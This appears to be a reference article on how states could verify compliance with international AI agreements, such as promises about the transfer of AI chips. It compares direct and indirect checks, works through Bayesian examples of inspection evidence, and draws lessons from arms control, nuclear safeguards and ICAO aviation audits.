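# Direct and Indirect Verification of Compliance in International AI Agreements

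## What is the difference between direct and indirect verification?

Verification is how each party to an international agreement finds out whether the others are complying. Arms control treaties and nuclear safeguards depend on it, and researchers have recently begun to study how it could be done for agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). In direct verification, the verifier examines the activity or object that the agreement regulates. In indirect verification, the verifier examines something else, such as another country's regulator or a building's power use, and infers from it whether the regulated activity or object complies.

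### A transfer of 10,000 chips

Suppose that one state sells another 10,000 AI chips and the buyer promises not to pass them on. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training AI models (building them from data) or running them, and companies usually install such chips in data centres. In this small international agreement, the seller is the verifier, the state or international body that wants to know whether another state is complying. The buyer is the prover, the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance. The same promise could cover AI-enabled devices, which are machines such as robots, vehicles or weapons that run an AI model on board.

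A state can be the verifier on one point and the prover on another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a transfer of chips, the buyer also needs to verify that it received its proper share and that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery. The seller has to prove both.

Real sales already come close to this case. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* caps the sales at the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, issued a broader interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced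 Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The stated reason is a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in those countries, meaning the movement of a device, or of its use, to a place, person or purpose that the agreement forbids.

The words "or of its use" matter because a chip can stay in its rack while a customer abroad rents its computing power over the internet. The same rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China. It also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who their customers are and who owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and says possible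 consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements. The United States sets these conditions on its own exports without a treaty, but it still has to find out what has happened to a chip in another country, as a treaty verifier would.

The simplest way to verify compliance is to visit the site, but the buyer may refuse even when every chip is in its place, because a visit reveals more than whether it has complied. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance may also make the prover less secure. An inspector who counts chips also learns where they are, and an armed force that relies on them would not want a rival to know that. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack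 his regime. The tradeoff is severe when the information is sensitive and when the method of checking exposes things unrelated to the agreement. It disappears if the verifier's intelligence services already know everything a visit would expose, and a method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would avoid it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the difficulty for AI is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

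### What states might agree on

States could make many promises about AI besides one about resale. Harack and colleagues sort the possible agreements into five families, based on what verifying each would require. In the first, a state transfers knowledge to another, such as research findings or techniques for making AI safer. In the second, it transfers resources, including chips, remote access to chips, finished models, money and AI-enabled devices. In the third, several states pool resources in a joint project with an international goal. In the fourth, states prepare for emergencies by building systems that detect dangerous computations, alert governments and respond. In the fifth, each state regulates the development or use of AI under shared rules, such as a limit on the size of models.

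The five families leave out two kinds of promise. A declaration of belief or intent produces nothing an outsider could observe, so nobody can verify it. A payment into a bank account needs no verification regime, because the recipient sees the money arrive. Most aspects of a chip transfer fall between these two cases. Everyone concerned can see that 10,000 chips have arrived, but their condition on arrival and their location two years later need to be verified.

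For one or two examples from each family, Harack and colleagues estimate whether states could verify compliance now, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
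| Pool resources | Joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" on transfers are familiar from older trade in nuclear and weapons technology. The sending state must judge the risk of misuse tolerable, and five more years of engineering would do little to change that. Regulation faces a newer obstacle because outsiders cannot reliably see what a data centre is computing. The estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that developers can spread the training of one model over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work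 too.

A chip transfer is also easier to verify than a rule on computation, because the seller knows how many chips it shipped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of rules on large-scale AI into two tasks: showing that the uses a state has declared comply, and showing that it has no undeclared ones. The second task is hard because it means proving that something, such as a hidden data centre, does not exist. A chip seller largely avoids this task. If it shipped 10,000 chips and can account for all of them in the buyer's data centre, none of them is anywhere else. Knowing where chips are also helps with more ambitious agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats it as the first step in enforcing a limit on large training runs. Inspectors establish where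 the chips are on a starting date, track them from then on, and only afterwards check what the chips are doing.

Many states would accept limits on their own AI work only if their rivals did the same, so they look for ways to verify that rivals comply. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, although each gains by defecting alone. When the players meet repeatedly, cooperation can last if each can detect the other's defection and respond to it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the two leading AI powers could cooperate on a wider range of shared risks if each were more confident that the other was upholding its commitments. The United States also has a commercial motive. It controls exports of high-end chips to whole countries, which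 affects harmless customers as well as military ones, and Baker and colleagues suggest that American firms could sell more if Washington could verify how buyers use the chips.

### Two meanings of "indirect"

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) generally defines monitoring as collecting information relevant to compliance, and verification as judging compliance at the political level. In practice, writers, including Ifft, blur the two terms, but the distinction helps explain indirect checks, in which the information is about one thing and the judgement is about another.

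Harack and colleagues call verification direct when a state or a central international institution examines the detailed behaviour of another state, and indirect when another layer of regulation, usually domestic, stands between the two. They mention the national AI safety institutes that several governments have been setting up as an example of such a layer. In one such arrangement, an international organisation would judge whether, and how completely, each state had written the agreed standards into its own law, while the state dealt with its own companies. Civil aviation, shipping and finance have comparable systems. Harack and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that a promise not to pass on AI-enabled devices "might imply" indirect verification.

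Under that definition, an international inspectorate can verify compliance directly, even though it could look like an intermediary because it stands between the states that created it. Harack and colleagues explain this in another footnote. An international organisation with the mandate, staff and authority to inspect activities for compliance, and to keep reporting on them, is doing direct verification because it has immediate access to the people, equipment and activities it needs to judge. If the same organisation assesses compliance through domestic regulators, the verification is indirect.

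It is reasonable to treat an international inspectorate as the verifier so long as the member states accept its findings as their own. Unlike most domestic regulators, the inspectorate does not take orders from the state under inspection. Each member state must still rely on the findings of an outside body, which is why states argue about how open international bodies should be to their members.

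Researchers who study the chips themselves use the terms differently. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI, restates the findings of Scher and Thiergart for a general audience. One option it describes for confirming that a data centre is not training a large model is to classify the work from power draw, bandwidth and other quantities measurable from outside. It warns, however, that "indirect methods" are hard to make robust against an opponent who is trying to cheat. The method is indirect even if no regulator is involved and the verifier owns the meter and reads it in person, because a meter measures electricity and the agreement concerns training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "directly" in a similar sense when it observes that many properties of advanced models are "difficult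 to verify directly", even for the companies that built them.

This reference uses "indirect verification" for both checks through an institution and checks through a measurement, though neither Harack and colleagues nor MIRI group them under one name. In verification through an intermediary, another body, usually the prover's own regulator, does the checking, and the verifier assesses that body. In verification through proxy evidence, the verifier observes one quantity and infers from it a property that it has not observed.

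These methods are grouped together because they share a structure. The verifier wants to know some fact A, for example that all the chips are still in the buyer's data centre. It checks a different fact B and infers A from it. That inference needs a premise connecting the two, and the check can be no more reliable than the premise. If B is a regulator's report, the premise is that the regulator is competent and honest. If B is a reading of power use, the premise is that permitted and forbidden work draw power in different patterns, and that nobody has disguised one as the other.

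The two premises can fail in different ways. A regulator may be short of staff, dependent on the companies it oversees, or under instructions from a government that has decided to cheat, in which case the regulator supplying the evidence is part of the party under suspicion. With a physical correlation, the prover can interfere with whatever produces the reading, and technical change can weaken the correlation without anyone intending it. MIRI lists more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites as likely causes of such weakening. A verifier that doubts a regulator can ask for its records or send its own staff along on a visit. A verifier that doubts a measurement needs better instruments, protection against tampering, and known samples of work to compare the readings with.

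### Four ways to check the same chips

Any check can therefore be classified in two separate ways, by who carries it out and by what they look at. For the 10,000 chips, this gives four combinations, and only the top left one is direct.

| | The check examines the chips | The check examines something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier carries it out** | The verifier's inspector reads the serial numbers on the chips. | The verifier measures how long signals take to travel to the chips and back. |
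| **Another institution carries it out** | A domestic regulator reads the serial numbers and reports to the verifier. | An international body audits a domestic regulator that relies on company paperwork. |

To see how they differ, imagine that a company in the buying state has secretly resold 300 of the chips.

Direct verification requires less inference than indirect verification, but it still requires some. An inspector who reads every serial number and finds only 9,700 needs little reasoning to conclude that some chips are missing, but must assume that the labels are genuine and that the hardware under each label is what it appears to be. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

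With signal delay, the verifier sends messages from servers at known locations and times the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply means that the chip is near the server. If the 300 chips are now on another continent, their replies arrive too late or not at all. The verifier observes only the delays, not the chips themselves, so it relies on each reply coming from the chip identified in it. Scher and Thiergart identify the weak point as the private key, a secret number stored in the chip and used to prove the chip's identity. Someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

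The domestic regulator also finds 9,700 chips. Its visit may be as thorough as the foreign inspector's, and its staff may know the data centre better. But the verifier learns the figure only if the regulator reports it, and the regulator answers to the government whose promise is in question. A government that had arranged the resale would not want the verifier to know, while an honest one would, if only to show that it was dealing with the company.

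In the last combination, the company's forms still list 10,000 chips. The regulator has collected the forms on time and filed them correctly, and the auditors find a well-run office with adequate powers and trained staff. Their report on the regulator is accurate, but the verifier cannot learn from it that 300 chips are missing. Better auditors would ask how often the regulator compares the forms with the chips in the racks, and might insist on watching it do so. The more of these checks they observe, the closer their audit comes to direct verification.

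Intermediaries can also be private companies or individuals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. A verifier using this system would be trusting a company with a commercial interest in the sale. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, both assessed by Baker and colleagues, are also indirect, because the verifier relies on witnesses to give an honest account of the regulated activity. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of both methods as unclear, since much depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

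Whether a check is direct or indirect depends on the rule being verified. Counting chips is a direct check on a promise not to transfer them. The same count is only weak, indirect evidence for a promise that no company from a certain country will use the chips, because they can all stay in their racks while a forbidden customer rents them from abroad. Similarly, a power meter gives indirect evidence about training, but it would be a direct check on an agreement that capped the electricity use of data centres. Negotiators can therefore make verification more direct by changing what they regulate, but they would then be regulating something further from what worries them.

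### Unilateral or cooperative, on-site or remote

Whether verification is direct or indirect is a separate question from whether it is unilateral or cooperative. Verification is unilateral when the verifier needs no help from the prover, as with satellite images and intelligence operations. It is cooperative when the prover actively tries to demonstrate its compliance. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because inspections are both direct and cooperative, while spying is unilateral and often indirect, since it works from fragments of information.

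Verification can be direct or indirect whether it is unilateral or cooperative. During the Cold War, American analysts counted Soviet missile launchers and bombers in photographs, which was unilateral and, for a treaty that limited those launchers and bombers, direct. They also learned to recognise missiles and aircraft by the distinctive crates in which the Soviet Union shipped them by sea. This was also unilateral, but it was indirect because the analysts saw only the crates. In cooperative verification, a government helps with a direct check when it admits foreign inspectors to a data centre, and with an indirect check when it sends its regulator's reports abroad.

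How much a verifier can learn without cooperation depends on what is being regulated. According to Harack and colleagues, the naval agreements of the early twentieth century did not need cooperative verification because states thought it infeasible to build a fleet in secret. Computation is far easier to hide. Satellites can pick out large data centres and power plants, and spies may learn much more, but neither gives reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's chips compute. Baker and colleagues set out six methods and describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible unilaterally. They add that third parties would find its results harder to confirm. Unilateral methods may be most useful for deterring false declarations, because a state that considers leaving a data centre off its list knows that someone may already have photographed it.

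The other distinction is whether the verifier works on site or remotely. Scher and Thiergart contrast two ways to locate chips. International inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, or the chips can report their own location. Inspection could begin at once but needs physical access. Remote reporting spares the prover these visits and may reveal only a chip's general location, but it probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. Here the on-site method happens to be direct and the remote one indirect, which is probably why people confuse the two distinctions.

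On-site checks can be indirect, and remote checks can be direct. An auditor who travels to the buyer's capital to read the regulator's files is on site but is carrying out an indirect check. An inspector who reads the power meter inside the data centre is also working from proxy evidence. Cameras that inspectors leave behind, however, let a verifier observe the regulated object directly by watching the racks from another continent. Under a proposal that Harack and colleagues call highly speculative, both states would inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container and seal it. The prover could then move the container anywhere, while instruments inside kept reporting to the verifier that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that its computations complied with the rules. The verifier would have continuous evidence from the regulated machines without knowing where they were.

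## How much can indirect evidence prove?

Checking the 10,000 chips rarely settles whether the buyer has kept its promise. A check makes a violation seem more or less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the check gives a wrong result. The same rule of probability applies to an inspector's count, a signal delay and a letter from a foreign regulator, so a verifier can use it to compare them.

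### From an inspection result to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence. Its simplest form for this purpose uses odds:

P(V | E) / P(C | E) = [P(V) / P(C)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | C)]

V stands for a violation by the buyer, C for compliance and E for the result of the check. P(E | V) is the probability of E given V, meaning the probability of getting that result if the buyer has broken its promise. The left side is the odds of a violation after the check. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before the check, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A result that is equally likely from an honest and a dishonest buyer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

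Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer has resold some chips, which is odds of 1 to 9. An inspection raises an alarm in 80% of violations and in 5% of compliant cases, perhaps because someone miscounts. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 80 divided by 5, or 16, so an alarm raises the odds to 16 to 9 and the probability of a violation to 64%. The inspection comes back clean in 20% of violations and 95% of compliant cases. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 and lowers the probability from 10% to 2.3%.

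These figures and the probabilities calculated from them below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a check on an AI agreement would catch a violation. A government can use the arithmetic to see which errors matter most, but not to decide how far to trust a particular inspection.

The probability that an alarm has caught a cheat is only 64% because honest buyers far outnumber cheats. Out of 1,000 such buyers, the 100 cheats would set off 80 alarms and the 900 honest ones would set off 45, so more than a third of all alarms would fall on honest buyers. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the 64% to 90%. Treaty drafters can help lower that rate with what *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) calls "collateral constraints", such as a rule that all restricted weapons stay at specified sites. Under a similar rule for chips, keeping one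 anywhere else would itself be a violation, so the verifier would not have to work out whether the buyer had sold it, lent it or sent it for repair.

### What gets lost on the way to the verifier

The buyer's own regulator could do the inspection instead. Suppose it is as skilled as the verifier's inspector, detecting 80% of violations and raising a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases, but passes on only half of the violations it detects. The verifier then learns of 40% of violations and receives a clean report for the other 60%. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is still 6.6%, nearly three times the chance after a clean direct inspection.

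An alarm from this regulator may be as strong evidence of a violation as before. If the regulator cannot tell true findings from false alarms and withholds half of each, the rates of true and false alarms both halve and their ratio stays at 16. An alarm still implies a 64% chance of violation, while a clean report leaves a 6.4% chance. A verifier should therefore discount such a regulator's clean reports more heavily than its alarms.

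Any indirect check depends on several events happening in turn. The resale has to leave a trace, such as an empty slot in a rack or an unexplained payment. Someone has to see the trace and recognise it, and then someone has to report it. The chance that the verifier hears of a violation is the product of the chances at each step, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

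P(report | V) = P(trace | V) × P(seen | trace, V) × P(reported | seen, V)

If three steps work 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the verifier hears of only 36% of violations. A chain of five steps that each work 90% of the time still fails in 41% of cases. Improving a strong step does little while a weak one remains. If the regulator in the example found every violation but still reported only half, a clean report would leave a 5.5% chance of a violation instead of 6.6%. If it reported everything it found but inspected no better, the figure would return to 2.3%. A verifier that pays for new instruments for the regulator may therefore gain less than if it spent the money on improving reporting.

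The probabilities also have to fit the specific violation suspected. A regulator might report nearly every offence by a small company but none ordered by its own minister. Its record in ordinary cases would then be a poor guide to violations ordered by the government, which worry the verifier most. If the regulator would issue a clean report whether or not a violation had occurred, the report leaves the suspicion at 10%.

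### What a second source adds

After two independent inspections with clean results, the verifier multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.21 twice, which lowers the chance of a violation to about 0.5%. The inspections are independent only if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely among violating buyers, and the same holds for false alarms among honest buyers. Two inspections that rely on the same falsified inventory do not meet this condition. The second adds no evidence, so the chance stays at the 2.3% reached after the first.

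Harack and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining imperfect checks. Parallel verification adds a second chain, so a cheat has to defeat several separate mechanisms. If it has a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past another, it has a 1% chance of getting past both, provided that the two are fully independent. Compound verification strengthens a step in a chain by using one component to protect a weak point in another. Their example is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the data it processes hidden from the machine's operator. An attacker with physical access might break the chip's protections, so the parties also monitor the chip from the factory to the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest using cameras to guard both the chips and the other verification equipment against tampering.

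Combining inspections has drawbacks. If two inspections each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest buyer has almost a 10% chance of facing at least one alarm. If one inspection raises an alarm and the other is clean, the chance of a violation is 27%, which is too high to rule out a violation and too low to establish one. Harack and colleagues add that each component may expose different secrets, so a combination can threaten the prover's security more than any single component.

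Independence is hardest to get when every source passes through the same government. A regulator, a customs office and a state electricity company have different staff and different records, and in normal times they may make unrelated mistakes. A government that had decided to cheat could silence all of them with one instruction. Suppose that in half of all violations the government orders two agencies to keep quiet, and in the other half each reports whatever it finds. Taken alone, each agency still passes on half of its true findings, as before, but the second now adds very little:

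| Clean results received | Remaining chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Two direct inspections, independent | 0.5% |
| Two direct inspections relying on one inventory | 2.3% |
| One domestic agency | 6.6% |
| Two domestic agencies that withhold findings independently | 4.2% |
| Two domestic agencies that one government silences together | 6.0% |

One direct inspection that finds no violation is stronger evidence of compliance than the reports of either pair of agencies. A verifier that must rely on domestic reports would gain more from a source the government does not control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records, than from another ministry.

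### Confirming a list and ruling out a secret

The examples so far concern chips that the seller shipped and can list. Checking for unlisted items is harder, and nuclear inspectors treat it as a separate task. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is where and what the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. According to the IAEA (2013), its comprehensive safeguards agreements give it the right and obligation to verify that states are not diverting declared material and that they have no undeclared nuclear activities.

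For the chip buyer, correctness means that the 10,000 chips are in the declared data centre. Completeness matters if the buyer also promises to have no hidden AI devices from any source. An inspector has no list of hidden devices to check. Reading every serial number in the declared data centres reveals almost nothing about an undeclared one, because the declared sites would look the same whether or not it existed.

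A search that finds nothing is evidence of compliance only to the extent that it would have found a violation if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden data centre, and that a search has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists and no chance of a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the data centre exists falls only to 7.2%.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how a nuclear safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, including Iraq's before 1991. The strongest later systems have had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an undetected violation would not be on record, and Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against these systems. If there were three attempts, a system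 with only a 50% chance of detecting each one would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all.

Establishing that a declaration is complete also takes time and cooperation. The IAEA contrasted South Africa, which cooperated through a long, difficult and eventually successful process, with North Korea, which cooperated less as problems emerged. The agency could not conclude whether North Korea's first declaration was complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared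 activities.

A verifier can make a negative claim more manageable by counting something that every violator needs. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of the world's AI chips a verifier can account for, the fewer remain for secret use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tries this calculation. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, leaving roughly a million. That number limits the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit is high. The paper considers a facility equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips difficult to conceal, and the untraced chips might fill ten such facilities. The limit would also be wrong if a state had a secret chip factory.

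Other methods look for the hidden site itself. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, including infrared, documents from the companies that supply data centres' specialised parts, and checks of a building against its plans for secret rooms. They expect these methods to struggle with an underwater site or one with strong operational security. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and analysis of the power grid. They calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is conspicuous on a grid, but they note that reactors on some aircraft carriers could produce that much off the grid. They also cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts, and about 500 data centres already exceed 10 megawatts.

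A verifier cannot simply multiply the chances of escaping each of these searches to find the chance of escaping them all. Burying a data centre and giving it its own generator weakens both the satellite search and the grid analysis, so the methods may fail together even though no government agency is involved. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders cannot easily estimate how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

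### How much certainty states have accepted

States have signed arms control treaties without certainty that the other side would comply, and Woolf notes that no treaty is completely verifiable. The best-known test of whether verification is good enough comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator. As the Carnegie Endowment (2020) restates it, monitoring must detect cheating early enough to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. Nitze applied the test in 1988, in Senate testimony defending a treaty to eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) quotes him claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without some sign of it reaching Washington.

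Under Nitze's test, the size of a violation and the time taken to detect it matter as well as the probability of detection. The loss of 300 chips out of 10,000 might be tolerable if 300 chips gave nobody an important advantage. Indirect checks can catch a violation sooner if they run more often. Suppose a diversion becomes dangerous after six months. An annual inspection that catches 80% of violations has about a 40% chance of catching this one in time, because half the time it comes too late. A monthly remote check that catches only 30% of violations has an 88% chance over the same six months, assuming each check has an independent chance of detection. Repeating the check will not help if it cannot detect the way the buyer moved the chips. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, monthly checks would also raise at least one false alarm against about a quarter of honest buyers in six months.

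American officials have disagreed about how small a violation the verifier must catch. Woolf explains that officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a Soviet early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Podvig and Woolf question the radar's military significance. Washington pursued the matter anyway, because the violation raised doubts about Soviet compliance with other agreements, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. Under Bayes' rule, even a small proven violation raises the starting suspicion for every later check.

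A low starting suspicion can make verification seem unnecessary. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian warheads, had no verification provisions. According to Woolf, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that neither side had an interest in evading it. A verifier that starts with a 1% suspicion of cheating is more confident of compliance before any check than one that started at 10% and has just received a clean inspection. High stakes make verification seem more necessary. Harack and colleagues say the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification protocol partly because the great powers believed secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. By contrast, states held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had solved the problem of verification.

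No formula can determine how a government should respond to a 64% chance of violation. Podvig and Woolf describe compliance findings as almost always a matter of judgement, sometimes political judgement. Evidence too weak to justify leaving an agreement can still justify asking for an explanation. The US-Soviet treaties set up commissions where each side could ask the other to explain a suspicious finding before accusing it of cheating.

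### A prover that expects to be checked

The calculations above treat the buyer's conduct as fixed, but the buyer knows that someone will check and can plan for it. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines one as a contest between an inspector and a party that may want to break a legal obligation. The inspector looks for a scheme that will, ideally, persuade the other party to obey. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which the thing under study ordinarily does not try to fool the investigator.

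A simple version shows what deterrence requires. Let d be the chance of detection, g the buyer's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if caught, with both measured against honest conduct. The buyer does better by complying when:

d × L > (1 − d) × g

The direct inspection, with d at 80%, deters a buyer if the loss exceeds a quarter of the gain. If the regulator passes on only half of its findings, d falls to 40%, and the loss must exceed one and a half times the gain. Halving the chance of detection therefore raises the necessary penalty sixfold. Weak evidence can still deter cheating if the response is severe enough, but it also makes a severe response harder to justify.

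*Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. This is close to Nitze's test, and it makes the timing of inspections important. A buyer that knows the inspection date can borrow back the missing chips, so inspectors keep their visits and any random sample of devices unpredictable. That is difficult to do through a domestic regulator if the suspected government approves the regulator's schedule.

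Deterrence also changes what each inspection result means. Suppose that the prospect of inspection cuts the share of violating buyers from 10% to 5%, and that those who still cheat are the ones best at hiding it, so inspections catch only 40% of them. An alarm now means a 30% chance of violation instead of 64%, and a clean result leaves a 3.2% chance instead of 2.3%. Each result is weaker evidence than before, even though the agreement is working better. If inspections deterred every violation, all alarms would be false. A verifier cannot judge a system by how many cheats it catches, because a system that deters violations and one that fails to detect them may both catch none.

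Some conduct is hard to deter even with good inspections. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that verification deterred militarily significant secret violations but had little effect on states that exploited ambiguous wording or slightly exceeded a limit to test the other side's reaction. A chip buyer could do something similar by lending 50 chips to a foreign company's local subsidiary and calling it domestic use. Better detection would not settle whether the loan broke the agreement unless the agreement had already defined "transfer".

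## How well has it worked to check states through their own regulators?

International bodies in aviation, finance and shipping verify compliance indirectly, by assessing the national regulators that check companies. Nuclear inspectors combine this approach with their own measurements. The track records of these systems help show how far a chip seller, or any other verifier, could rely on another country's AI regulator.

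### A proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would decide whether each country's laws and enforcement met a common standard, and other countries would limit trade with those that failed. The plan does not cover AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

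Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Each government would then write the standards into its own law and have a regulator enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing law as an example. A company would need one licence to train large models, and another for each model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone running a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence. To keep it, the operator would have to account for every chip it bought, protect models against theft and refuse computing power to unlicensed developers.

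The organisation's assessors would then read the country's law and judge whether the regulator could reliably enforce it, probably by asking whether the system achieved a set of defined results. They would not normally inspect companies. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the state would still have to punish violations itself. Trager and colleagues support this option with a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company and doubted that people would put the same trust in a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift. The comparison also counts against the main plan, which leaves most inspections to the country whose compliance is in question.

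Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Under most agreements, some government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under the stronger version, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that states would find this version harder to agree on, and that it might collapse if a country with a large market left.

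The plan appeals to the leading AI states mainly because it protects their secrets. A foreign inspector who learned enough to judge an advanced model might also learn how to build one, whereas a domestic regulator would keep that knowledge at home. Some risk to secrets would remain, because the international organisation would need technical knowledge to write good standards. For example, if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold based on computation would become too lax, but telling the organisation about the discovery could reveal it to rivals. A state could recommend a new standard without explaining the technical reason, but Trager and colleagues expect that such recommendations might persuade fewer governments.

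### Aviation: auditing the inspectors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors examine the authority that licenses and inspects a country's airlines, the law that gives the authority its powers, and the country's arrangements for investigating accidents. They do not decide whether a particular airline is safe.

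ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the method and gives results for 2022 to 2024. Auditors in those years worked from a list of 790 standard questions, leaving out any that did not apply, such as questions about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. When a state could not produce enough evidence of compliance, they marked the question "not satisfactory". The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

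score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Among the 159 states with results under the current system, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO put the worldwide average for 2025 at 69%. The questions fall into eight groups, and states have improved much more on some than on others:

| What the questions cover | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
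| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Agencies and their funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

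Scores for laws, regulations, agencies, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for licensing companies, monitoring them and making them fix problems rose by an average of only 3.7. The gap between scores for aviation law and scores for resolving safety problems widened slightly over the decade, from 18.8 points to 21.2. It is far wider in western and central Africa, where the average state scored 83% on its law and 36% on resolving problems.

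One likely reason is that paperwork is easier to correct and check. ICAO can confirm a new law or written procedure from documents the state sends, but it usually has to send a team to confirm that inspectors follow the procedure.

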